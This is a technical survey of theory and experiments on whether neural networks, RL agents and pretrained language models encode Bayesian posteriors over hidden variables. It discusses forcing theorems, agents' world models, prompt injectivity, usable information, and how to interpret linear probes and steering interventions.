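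ln P(token) = ln P₁(sub-token 1) + … + ln P₅(sub-token 5)

Such sums vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. A 12-dimensional final-layer state can therefore produce every correct output exactly. The joint belief would be awkward to store there, because the readout would have to take its logarithm.

To test whether networks favor the factored format even when it loses information, Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five parts depend on each other. At every noise level, the networks compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed near that size at low noise, but at high noise they later expanded as training recovered the information that the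 factored format had lost. This is good evidence of a bias in how transformers learn. The networks passed through, and at low noise stayed in, a format that optimal prediction rules out.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether next-token training makes a network encode more than next-token prediction requires. According to the paper, the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that part's next sub-token, so a network that encoded only those probabilities would also encode the beliefs.

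### A posterior over known tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, study a case where the hidden variable is the task itself. In one experiment, each training sequence consists of rolls of one six-sided die from a fixed collection of biased dice. The network has to work out which die it is seeing. Yan and colleagues define a task vector for each die as the average hidden state after many rolls of it, relative to the average over all dice. They report that after fewer rolls the state is approximately

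h ≈ overall average + Σ αₖ θₖ + a vector for the latest roll

where θₖ is the task vector of die k and αₖ is its posterior probability.

The theorem shows that this format is sufficient. If a layer's state has this form and some further structural conditions hold, two more transformer blocks can turn it into an approximately optimal prediction. The theorem does not rule out other formats, and the paper presents it as a result about expressivity. For a large collection of dice, correct predictions alone would not give the posterior in linear form. With more than six dice, the emission matrix has more columns than rows and cannot have full column rank, so no linear map from next-roll probabilities recovers every possible posterior. The evidence that the networks nevertheless mix their task vectors in these proportions is experimental.

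Yan and colleagues also prove a necessity result, which limits the role of the posterior and does not require the network to encode it. If a network predicts accurately for dice it was not trained on, and its readout varies smoothly with its state, the state has to leave the region that the task vectors span whenever the new tasks vary in many more directions than the task vectors do. For example, if the training collection contains only two dice, every mix of their task vectors lies on a line, while the probabilities of an arbitrary die vary in five dimensions. In the experiments, the state left this region only after training on a sufficiently diverse collection. The networks then encoded statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face had come up, in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. For an unfamiliar die, the sufficient statistic is those counts rather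 than a posterior over the training dice.

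## Agents that act: what optimal choices require

An agent that outputs only an action reveals less about its state than a network that reports a probability. Suppose an agent can buy x* at a price b, gaining x* − b if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. The expected gain from accepting is E[x* | X] − b, so the agent should accept exactly when the posterior mean exceeds the price. If it knows the price in advance, a single binary value in its state is enough for it to choose optimally. But if the price arrives only after the agent has formed its state, that state must determine the exact posterior mean for its choices to be optimal, whatever the noise. Experiments with trained agents are consistent with a more general rule that good decisions require the state to contain the information they depend on, but don't require it to contain anything else.

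### An offer at an unforeseen price

The agent reads its observations, forms a state Z, learns the price, and then chooses using only Z and the price. The price carries no information about x* and can fall in any interval. The prior has a finite mean, so the offer has a well-defined expected value.

Suppose two sets of observations have different posterior means, m₁ < m₂, but leave the agent in the same state. At any price between m₁ and m₂, the agent should refuse if the mean is m₁ and accept if it is m₂. But its state and the price are the same in both cases, so even if it randomises, it accepts with the same probability in both. The right probability is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the agent can't choose optimally in both. An optimal agent's state must therefore determine the posterior mean, except on observations of probability zero.

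The proof does not depend on the shape of the posterior. With Laplace noise, the optimal probability report for a threshold at 1 is the same after observations of −1 and 1 as after two observations of 0.451. The posterior means are 0 and 0.451, so at a price of 0.2 the agent should refuse after the first pair and accept after the second.

The state has to contain the posterior mean in particular because the agent's gain is proportional to x*. For the Laplace data set (−2, 1, 1), x* exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.56, but the posterior mean is 0.427. An agent rewarded for correctly answering "is x* above 0.5?" should say yes, but an agent offered x* at a price of 0.5 should refuse, because its less likely losses would outweigh its gains on average.

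As with squared error, a linear readout requires the hidden state to encode the posterior mean linearly. If the agent accepts whenever a weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant, exceeds the price, its choices are optimal at every price only if that total equals the posterior mean. Changing the total changes the highest price the agent will pay.

We can also calculate what an imprecise state costs. Let the price be spread evenly over a range of width W that covers every possible posterior mean m, and let m_Z = E[x* | Z] be the best estimate from the state. An agent that makes the best use of its state chooses wrongly only at prices between m and m_Z, and its average loss is

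E[(m − m_Z)²] / (2W)

Choosing well at random prices is therefore equivalent to estimating x* under squared error. If x* is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and the prices cover the same range, a typical gap of 0.05 between m and m_Z lowers the expected payoff by 0.00125 per offer. That is 3 percent of the benefit of knowing x* exactly instead of only the prior, so the incentive to estimate x* very precisely is weak.

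Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a closely related theorem for events. Here x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the posterior mean is the event's probability. The agent chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, which plays the role of the price. If the agent faces K lotteries with evenly spaced chances, the share it turns down is an estimate of the event's probability, with a mean squared error of at most

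2δ + 1/(4K²)

where δ is the agent's average regret, meaning the fraction of the best achievable chance of winning that it gives up. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the bound rises to 0.15. The theorem also covers agents that randomise.

Varying the price is essential, because Nayebi shows that fair bets, in which the agent bets for or against an event, may never reveal the probabilities, however many events they cover. For example, suppose future observations will all be 0 with probability r and will all be 1 otherwise. The best bet on any event is the same for every r between one half and 1, so the agent's bets don't reveal whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. Fair bets do force the state to separate histories that call for opposite bets. If an event has probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after another, an agent whose state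 is the same after both histories wins half of its bets on average, when it could have won three quarters.

### Offers on several coordinates

When x* has several coordinates, the offers can be for combinations c · x*, such as bundles of food and water. The agent learns the bundle and the price only after forming its state. By the same argument, the state must determine c · m for every bundle the agent might be offered, where m is now the vector of posterior means. If the bundles span all D dimensions, these values determine m.

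This is the same full-rank condition as before, but here it is enough for any noise and any prior with a finite mean, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. It is enough even for the prior on two squares, under which two perpendicular yes/no questions did not determine the mean. But if the agent knew in advance which bundle it would be offered, it could track only that bundle's value.

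With offers of this kind, the state does not have to record the posterior variance. In the earlier Gaussian example, one observation of 1.5 and three averaging 1.0 give the same posterior mean, 0.75, so the agent can use the same state for both, as it could under squared error.

The variance starts to matter if the agent can buy another observation before deciding. When the offer's price is 0.75, another observation is worth 0.16 on average to an agent that has seen one and 0.09 to an agent that has seen three. If the observation costs 0.12, only the first agent should buy it, so an optimal state must now distinguish the two agents' situations. The state would also have to determine the variance if the agent could be offered x*² at an unforeseen price, because it would then have to determine the posterior means of both x* and x*².

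### What recurrent agents remember

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and usually must take a sequence of actions. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much information such agents' hidden states contain about the belief state. They trained recurrent networks to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally.

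One task was a T-shaped maze. An observation at the start shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this for 50 or 100 steps. In a variant, the agent sometimes moves in a random direction. The other was a mountain hike, in which the agent observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

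Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the belief exactly in the mazes and approximated it with a large set of sampled states in the hikes. To estimate the mutual information between hidden state and belief, they trained a separate network to give high scores to matching pairs and low scores to shuffled pairs. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

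The information generally rose during training, along with the agents' rewards. In the 50-step maze without random moves, the belief always identifies one of 102 states, so the information can be at most log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

But choosing the right actions in this maze takes only one bit of memory. The agent can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, and in the corridor it should always move right, so it only has to remember where the treasure is. The other 5.67 bits specify the agent's position. The networks needed the position because they had to output Q-values, and each extra step to the treasure lowers the discounted reward by 2 percent. The high information is therefore evidence of what accurate value estimates require, which is much more than optimal actions require.

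Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that drifted at random and affected neither the rewards nor the rest of the environment. The agents received noisy observations of these variables. As training went on, the hidden states generally contained more information about the belief over the relevant variables and less about the belief over the irrelevant ones. In some runs this continued long after the agent had learned the optimal policy.

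Optimal decisions allow this forgetting but do not require it. In the maze, one type of recurrent network did not lose information about the irrelevant variables. When there were four irrelevant variables, another type still had more information about them than about the relevant ones after training, because beliefs about the irrelevant variables had more entropy. The method gives only a lower bound on the information, so a fall in the estimate could also mean that the information had become harder to detect.

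### High reward from inaccurate predictions

Some agents contain an explicit latent world model, which encodes observations as an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (October 2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that acting well often does not require predicting well.

They tested three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. They encoded the start of an episode, fed in the recorded actions and had the model predict its later states without further observations. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is the R² between these predictions and the states the model encodes from the real observations.

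DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards with low consistency, especially when they learned from images. On the cart task, TD-MPC2's consistency ten steps ahead was 97 percent when it received the physical variables directly but 30 percent when it received images. Giving the image-based version the true velocities raised its consistency to 81 percent but changed the reward little.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also analysed a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 control tasks at once. Across the tasks, reward and consistency 30 steps ahead were uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.11, p = 0.56). The lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 30 tasks and they differed in many ways. The individual tasks give stronger evidence. In several of them, including most of those with a simulated walker, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward although its consistency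 was close to zero.

This is possible because TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value function to evaluate where each plan ends. It then takes one action, receives a new observation and plans again, so prediction errors have little time to accumulate. It needs to compare the actions available now well, which doesn't require predicting every part of its latent state 30 steps ahead.

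To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the learned reward, value and policy components and planned with the latent predictions alone. Swinging up the pendulum or the pole then required plans of at least 20 to 50 steps. Models trained on the physical variables still scored about 900 out of roughly 1,000, but image-based models scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the pole. Both kinds of model did well in the reaching task, where planning one step ahead is enough.

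These results are compatible with those of Lambrechts and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The maze agents had to remember the treasure's location because nothing at the junction revealed it. The 30-task agent received the physical variables at every step, so it had little to infer from the past. In the three smaller tasks, probes of the latent states recovered positions accurately and velocities somewhat less accurately, even for most of the image-based models. The states therefore contained much of what the agents needed for their decisions, although long-range predictions were poor.

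### A world model in the policy

These findings may seem to contradict a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It is about the transition probabilities of an environment, such as the probability P that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

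√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and an optimal agent, this is 0.065.

The proof resembles the price argument. The agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the transition occurs at most r times in a fixed number of attempts or that it occurs more than r times. As r rises, an optimal agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r", and the value of r at the switch is the median number of occurrences. With ten attempts and P = 0.3, "at most 2" has probability 0.38 and "at most 3" has probability 0.65, so the agent switches at r = 3. An outsider who sees this switch can conclude that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36.

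Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy provides no information about the transition probabilities. Such goals only require the agent to choose between options, like accepting or declining a single offer at a known price.

The theorem is about the agent's behaviour over many goals, and it does not establish what the hidden state contains on any one occasion. In this setting P is a fixed property of the environment, so the agent can learn it in training and store it in its weights. When the agent pursues a particular goal, its activations need only contain the right choice for that goal. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. If P varied from trial to trial, and the agent had to infer it before learning its goal, the price argument would apply, and the state would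 have to contain an approximate estimate of P.

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the environment fully and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise in a fully observed environment, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

Value estimates can reveal a world model too. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the fact that an action's Q-value is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For a given state and action, this gives one linear equation per goal:

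Q = M P

Here P is the list of next-state probabilities, Q contains one value per goal, and each row of M gives the value of reaching each next state under one goal. One goal is rarely enough to determine P when the environment is random, because different transition probabilities can give the same average value. The equations have only one solution if the columns of M are linearly independent, which requires at least as many goals as states. The goals must then span the space of states, just as the bundles on offer must span the dimensions of x*.

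In practice, Letcher and colleagues often needed fewer goals. For an agent that moves a two-jointed arm, four goals were enough to extract an accurate model, even though the arm's positions and velocities vary continuously. The agent had trained only on goals about position, but planning with the extracted model was also nearly optimal for goals about velocity.

This could reconcile the theorem with the inaccurate latent predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that an agent's policy and value networks may implicitly contain information missing from its explicit world model, and that this information could make up for the explicit model's errors. Most of the agents they studied had trained on a single task, so neither theorem guarantees that an accurate model can be recovered from their choices or values. Extracting a model from the same agents' values would show whether this is possible.

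## Pretrained language models: what a probe shows

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, for which nobody can list the hidden variables or calculate the correct posteriors. Researchers nevertheless use probes to argue that these models track quantities they never receive directly. Three studies from 2026 look for posteriors in pretrained models or in a small network trained on realistic text. Their results are easier to interpret in light of a 2025 theorem, which implies that a language model's hidden state almost always preserves the whole prompt, including all the information it contains about any hidden variable.

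### Nearly every transformer preserves its prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer states at the last token. The theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that every component is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent.

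In the proof, the squared distance between two prompts' states is an analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. A step of gradient descent is analytic too and cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so this probability is still zero after training.

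Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm moves through the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It requires the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

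If different prompts always give different states, then I(x*; Z) = I(x*; X) for every hidden variable x*. By the lemma for one noisy quantity, the state then determines the whole posterior, including its mean, under any prior. But the theorem also covers untrained transformers with random weights, so the fact that the state determines the posterior mean is not evidence that a model has learned to infer anything.

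This does not contradict the earlier example in which a transformer predicts perfectly although its state does not encode the opening token. That example requires two states to be identical, which random weights almost never produce, though the states can still be too close for any practical probe to separate. In these networks, the continuity of the weights preserves the information whether or not the task requires it.

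The theorem treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the state at one position consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold at most 32,768 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so one state cannot distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 1,930 tokens. (Ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token.) *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models for collisions, where different prompts produce the same state. It found none at normal precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes long, nearly identical prompts whose final states move closer together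 as the prompts get longer, until the computer's arithmetic cannot separate them.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Apart from such limits of precision, this is correct, but it also makes a probe a poor test of whether information is present. A probe can test whether a particular kind of reader can extract that information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) applies a similar standard to invertibility, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

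### Information that a probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes this idea precise. Choose a family V of allowed readers, each of which turns a state Z into a probability distribution for a target Y. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average of −ln P(Y) that any reader in the family achieves, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest average without access to Z. The usable information is the difference:

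I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readers, it is closely related to the r² of a linear probe. Suppose each reader outputs a Gaussian of variance 1/2 centred on a linear function of Z. Then −ln P(Y) is the squared error plus a constant. Without Z, the best reader predicts the average of Y, and its mean squared error is the variance of Y. The usable information is therefore

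I_V(Z → Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error) = r² × Var(Y)

A linear probe's r² is thus an exact measure of a property that depends on both the hidden state and the method used to read it. A random transformer and a trained one can have the same mutual information with x* but very different values of r².

When computation raises usable information, it creates no new information and, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, only makes existing information more usable.

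The amount of training data matters as well as the type of reader. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study why engineers often clean up or compress data before classifying it. They first prove that for two classes no such processing can help the optimal classifier, in line with the data processing inequality. They then analyse a classifier that has to learn from examples. The data are d-dimensional and come from two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud. The classifier averages N training examples from each class and assigns a new point to the nearer average. For large d its error rate is approximately

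1 − Φ( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where √S is half the distance between the true class centres, in units of the noise standard deviation.

The processing step is a projection from d dimensions to k that keeps the line joining the two centres. It adds no information about the class, and it replaces d with k in the formula. With d = 2,000, S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, the error rate is 26 percent. Projecting to 1,000 dimensions lowers it to 20 percent. The optimal classifier has an error rate of 6.7 percent with or without the projection. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the projection lowers the approximate error at every finite N, and that the benefit vanishes as N grows. In their experiments, removing noise from photographs also reduced the errors of an image classifier, even when they trained the denoiser without clean images.

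A probe is a classifier that learns from a limited number of examples in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, so a layer can make it more accurate simply by discarding irrelevant variation. A probe trained on too few examples can also fail to recover a quantity that a linear map would recover perfectly.

### Llama reading Gaussian numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a problem with a known hidden variable. They gave it long comma-separated lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, each list drawn from a single Gaussian and rounded. The model had no additional training on the task. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the Gaussian.

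They then recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. For means from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations lay along a smooth, strongly curved path. The activations formed a second curve when the mean stayed at 500 and the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

With 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last, a linear probe identified which of nine means had generated a list. Rounding the sample mean of 100 numbers to the nearest of the nine values would also be right about 99 percent of the time. The directions the probe used changed gradually with the mean. A probe trained to separate lists with means of 300 and 350 was less accurate on pairs of larger means, so no single direction worked equally well across the whole range.

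The high accuracy at the first layer may require little learning. There are 1,000 number tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the input) are probably linearly independent. If so, a linear map can recover each number from its embedding, and the same map turns an average of embeddings into an average of numbers. An attention layer that averages over earlier positions would therefore make the sample mean linearly recoverable. Sarfati and colleagues don't report probing an untrained Llama, a test that would show how much of the 87 percent comes from this effect.

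We can also ask what exact predictions would force the last layer to contain. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the log probability of the number n is

ln P(n) = (m/σ²) n − (1/(2σ²)) n² + constant

Apart from a final normalisation step, the logits are linear functions of the last-layer state. If the predictions were exactly Gaussian, linear maps would therefore recover m/σ² and 1/σ² from the state. When σ is fixed, m is also linear in the state, so the states for different means could lie on a straight line. Accurate predictions do not require the curvature, so it is mostly a finding about how Llama works.

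When σ varies, m is a ratio of two linearly encoded quantities, so no single linear map has to recover it. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the state for any mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other, but the predictions missed the true states. This encoding may explain why. Adding the shifts would fail even for an ideal predictor, because the effect of changing the mean depends on σ. Raising the mean from 500 to 700 changes m/σ² by 0.02 when σ is 100, but by only 0.005 when σ is 200.

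Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer states from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to change the prediction to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The usual method adds a multiple of the difference between two average states, here those for means of 700 and 300. Adding half of this difference made the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving the states along a curve fitted through the average states for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100. Steering along the difference between two probe directions also distorted the predictions. Following the gradual change in the probe's directions worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

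The failure of straight-line steering is more surprising than it looks. Halfway between the log probabilities of the two Gaussians, the squared distances average to

½(n − 300)² + ½(n − 700)² = (n − 500)² + 40,000

which gives a Gaussian centred on 500 with the original width. If Llama's predictions were exactly Gaussian, adding half the difference would have worked, except that the final normalisation might have made the result too narrow. The extra width therefore suggests that the predictions are not Gaussian in their tails. At 700, a Gaussian centred on 300 is about 3,000 times lower than at its peak, so errors there cost almost nothing in training. Halfway between the two states, those errors affect the middle of the new distribution.

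Last-layer interventions are weak evidence that the model uses an estimate of the mean. Only the normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so a state close to those for a mean of 500 must produce a similar prediction. To show that Llama computes an estimate and then uses it, one would have to change the estimate in an earlier layer and check whether the later layers produce the corresponding prediction.

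The curves describe the predicted distribution of the next number, not the posterior over the mean. After 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is only about 3. Encoding that uncertainty would barely improve next-number prediction. If σ is known and the prior is flat, the standard deviation of the optimal prediction after ten numbers is only 5 percent larger than σ, and the difference shrinks as more numbers arrive.

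In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's predicted mean soon settled at the new value. The width of its predicted distribution grew at first, then returned to normal after about 300 tokens. A Bayesian observer that assumed a single Gaussian for the whole list would adapt far more slowly. Even 300 numbers after the jump, it would predict a mean of 392 with a standard deviation of 196.

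Llama is therefore not optimal under that assumption, but it may be close to optimal under a prior that allows sudden changes, which seems sensible for text. It also adapted faster to later jumps when the list switched back and forth repeatedly. Nobody knows what prior the model learned in pretraining, so the experiment can't establish what its exact posterior should be.

### A hidden variable planted in text

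Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoids this problem by creating the hidden variable and training a new network on the resulting text. The teacher, the language model Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents. As it generated each token, Jerpelea added one of eight fixed vectors to its activations, which slightly changed the words it produced. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

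The hidden variable is which of the eight vectors is active, and its eight values form a ring. At each token it stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring values, so it keeps the same value for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea removed the effect of earlier vectors from the teacher's memory at every step, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current value.

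This makes the exact posterior computable. Let b(i) be the probability of value i before the new token, and T(i, j) the probability of moving from i to j. After the token x, the posterior is

b_new(j) ∝ P_j(x | text) × Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j)

where P_j is the teacher's probability for that token while vector j is active. The "optimal observer" that applies this rule identifies the current value 76.2 percent of the time.

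The student was a transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text alone. A linear probe on its best layer predicted the optimal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable value was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Some shortfall was unavoidable because the observer used the teacher's exact probabilities, which the student had to learn from examples. Training also rewarded learning them only weakly, since the hidden variable contributed only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token.

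The control was a second student trained on text written with the same eight vectors, but in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven values with equal probability. It still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent when probed on the ring documents. Most of the main student's score therefore does not depend on having learned the ring.

That doesn't make the score of 0.41 an artefact, because the control would also benefit from inferring which vector was active, by the same rule with a different T. The two posteriors are often similar because both rely on the same evidence from the words. They differ most after a change. Before the next token arrives, the ring rule gives each neighbour a probability of 0.025, which is 3.5 times what the control's rule gives, and gives the five more distant values zero. Only the difference of 0.08 in R² could reflect knowledge of the ring.

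Jerpelea tested this by comparing the two students only on tokens before the variable first changed, where the transition rule hardly matters, and found that their scores matched. This argues against the simpler explanation that the main student was a better network. However, Jerpelea reports only one student of each kind, so we don't know how much the difference would vary between training runs. A more direct test would calculate both posteriors for the same documents and check whether each student's activations fit its own posterior better than the other's.

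A third student was trained on text written without any added vectors. Its probe had a low R² but predicted the current value correctly more often than chance, because the eight features also occur in ordinary text. Probing only the main student could not have revealed this.

Jerpelea also asked whether the eight values form a ring in the activations. The average states for the eight values initially appeared in ring order, but a state that still carries traces of the previous value would produce the same pattern, since the previous value is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. A circle in the correct order still explained 38 percent of the variance among the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The effect is small, since the average over all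 orders is exactly 2/7, or 29 percent, for any eight points. Jerpelea did no causal experiments, so it is unknown whether the student uses this arrangement or the probed posterior.

### Searching without ground truth

Ordinary text has no planted variable to probe for, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the shape that a posterior would have. Beliefs about three possible hidden values fill a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and beliefs about four fill a tetrahedron. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9B and found thirteen groups whose activity fitted such a shape. The corners of these shapes seemed to correspond to distinctions such as first, second and third person.

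A triangle can arise without any beliefs, for example if three features are active in three different kinds of context. Levinson therefore tested whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either for states near the corners or for states in the interior. None of three comparison groups, made from random sets of features, passed. (A caption mentions one that did, but the results beneath it show none.)

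Five passes among the real groups and none among the random ones is weak evidence of a difference. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real or random, all five passes would fall among the 13 real groups 29 percent of the time. The test also favours the position over a single feature, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers. Even a three-way label that represents no uncertainty could beat any single feature, since one feature may separate first person from the rest but not second from third. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be fairer.

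The causal results are ambiguous too. Levinson pushed activations toward a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The best real group scored 0.419, but the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, a range that overlaps with most of the real groups' scores. In the best group, one of the three corners was barely recognisable even in text without intervention. The group's coordinates also predicted nothing in the interior of the triangle, where a genuine mixture should matter most.

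Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says the main obstacle is the lack of ground truth. Without labelled texts, nobody can check whether a point halfway between "first person" and "third person" represents equal uncertainty between the two. The method was only partly accurate even when the ground truth was known. On a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes, it found all five, but the mean R² for their belief states was 0.61.

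### How to read a probe result

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information usable by that type of probe, on inputs like those in the test. To attribute this information to learning, a researcher has to subtract what the same probe can extract from the raw input and from an untrained copy of the network. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional version of usable information that could do this, because it measures what one source adds to another for a given type of probe.

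Evidence that a model encodes a posterior rather than a related summary must come from test cases where the two differ. In the number task, these could be lists with the same sample mean but different lengths, which call for different uncertainty about the true mean. In the planted-variable task, they are the tokens just after a change. If these cases are rare, a probe can fail on them and still have a high average score.

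A failed probe shows only that this probe, with this much data, could not extract the quantity from this layer. A linear probe for the mean of Llama's numbers could fail across different standard deviations even if the model's predictions were perfect. A better target would be m/σ², because exact predictions would force the last layer to encode it linearly. If a probe for m/σ² failed despite ample data, we could conclude that the predictions were not exactly Gaussian.

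Control models measure different things depending on how they differ from the model under study. A network trained on unmodified text shows what the probe can recover from ordinary language, while one trained with different transitions isolates the effect of the transition rule. Jerpelea's R² of 0.49 looks impressive compared with the student trained on unmodified text but modest compared with the one trained with different transitions, and both comparisons are valid.

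An intervention gives the strongest evidence that a model uses an encoded quantity when changing the quantity by a known amount changes the output by the amount the theory predicts and leaves other features of the output alone. Straight-line steering of Llama failed this test because it changed the width of the predictions as well as the mean. A model that fails may still use the quantity, since the intervention may have produced a state that never occurs naturally. Interventions also need controls, as Levinson's random groups show.

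### Which premises can be checked

How far anyone can check the premises of the forcing theorems depends on where the text came from.

| Premise | Gaussian numbers | Planted variable | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are exact posterior probabilities | Only relative to an assumed prior | Yes, by comparison with the optimal observer's predictions | No |
| The noise is known | Yes, the experimenter sets it | Yes, from the teacher's token probabilities | No |
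| The questions span the hidden variable | Yes, the next-number distribution determines the mean and width | Yes, by testing whether the teacher's eight distributions are linearly independent | Only for a proposed list of hidden values whose token distributions are known |

For ordinary text, researchers can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 20 percent probability are correct 20 percent of the time. But calibration is much weaker than exactness. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of days, even with no information about that day's weather. Low prediction loss is better evidence, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on natural language, so nobody knows how far a model is from it.

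Even without these premises, a language model's last-layer state determines any quantity that one can calculate from its next-token probabilities, because the model computes those probabilities from that state. This holds whether or not the probabilities are optimal. If the quantity is a weighted sum of logits, a linear map recovers it from the state after the final normalisation. But a researcher can calculate the quantity directly from the output, without a probe.
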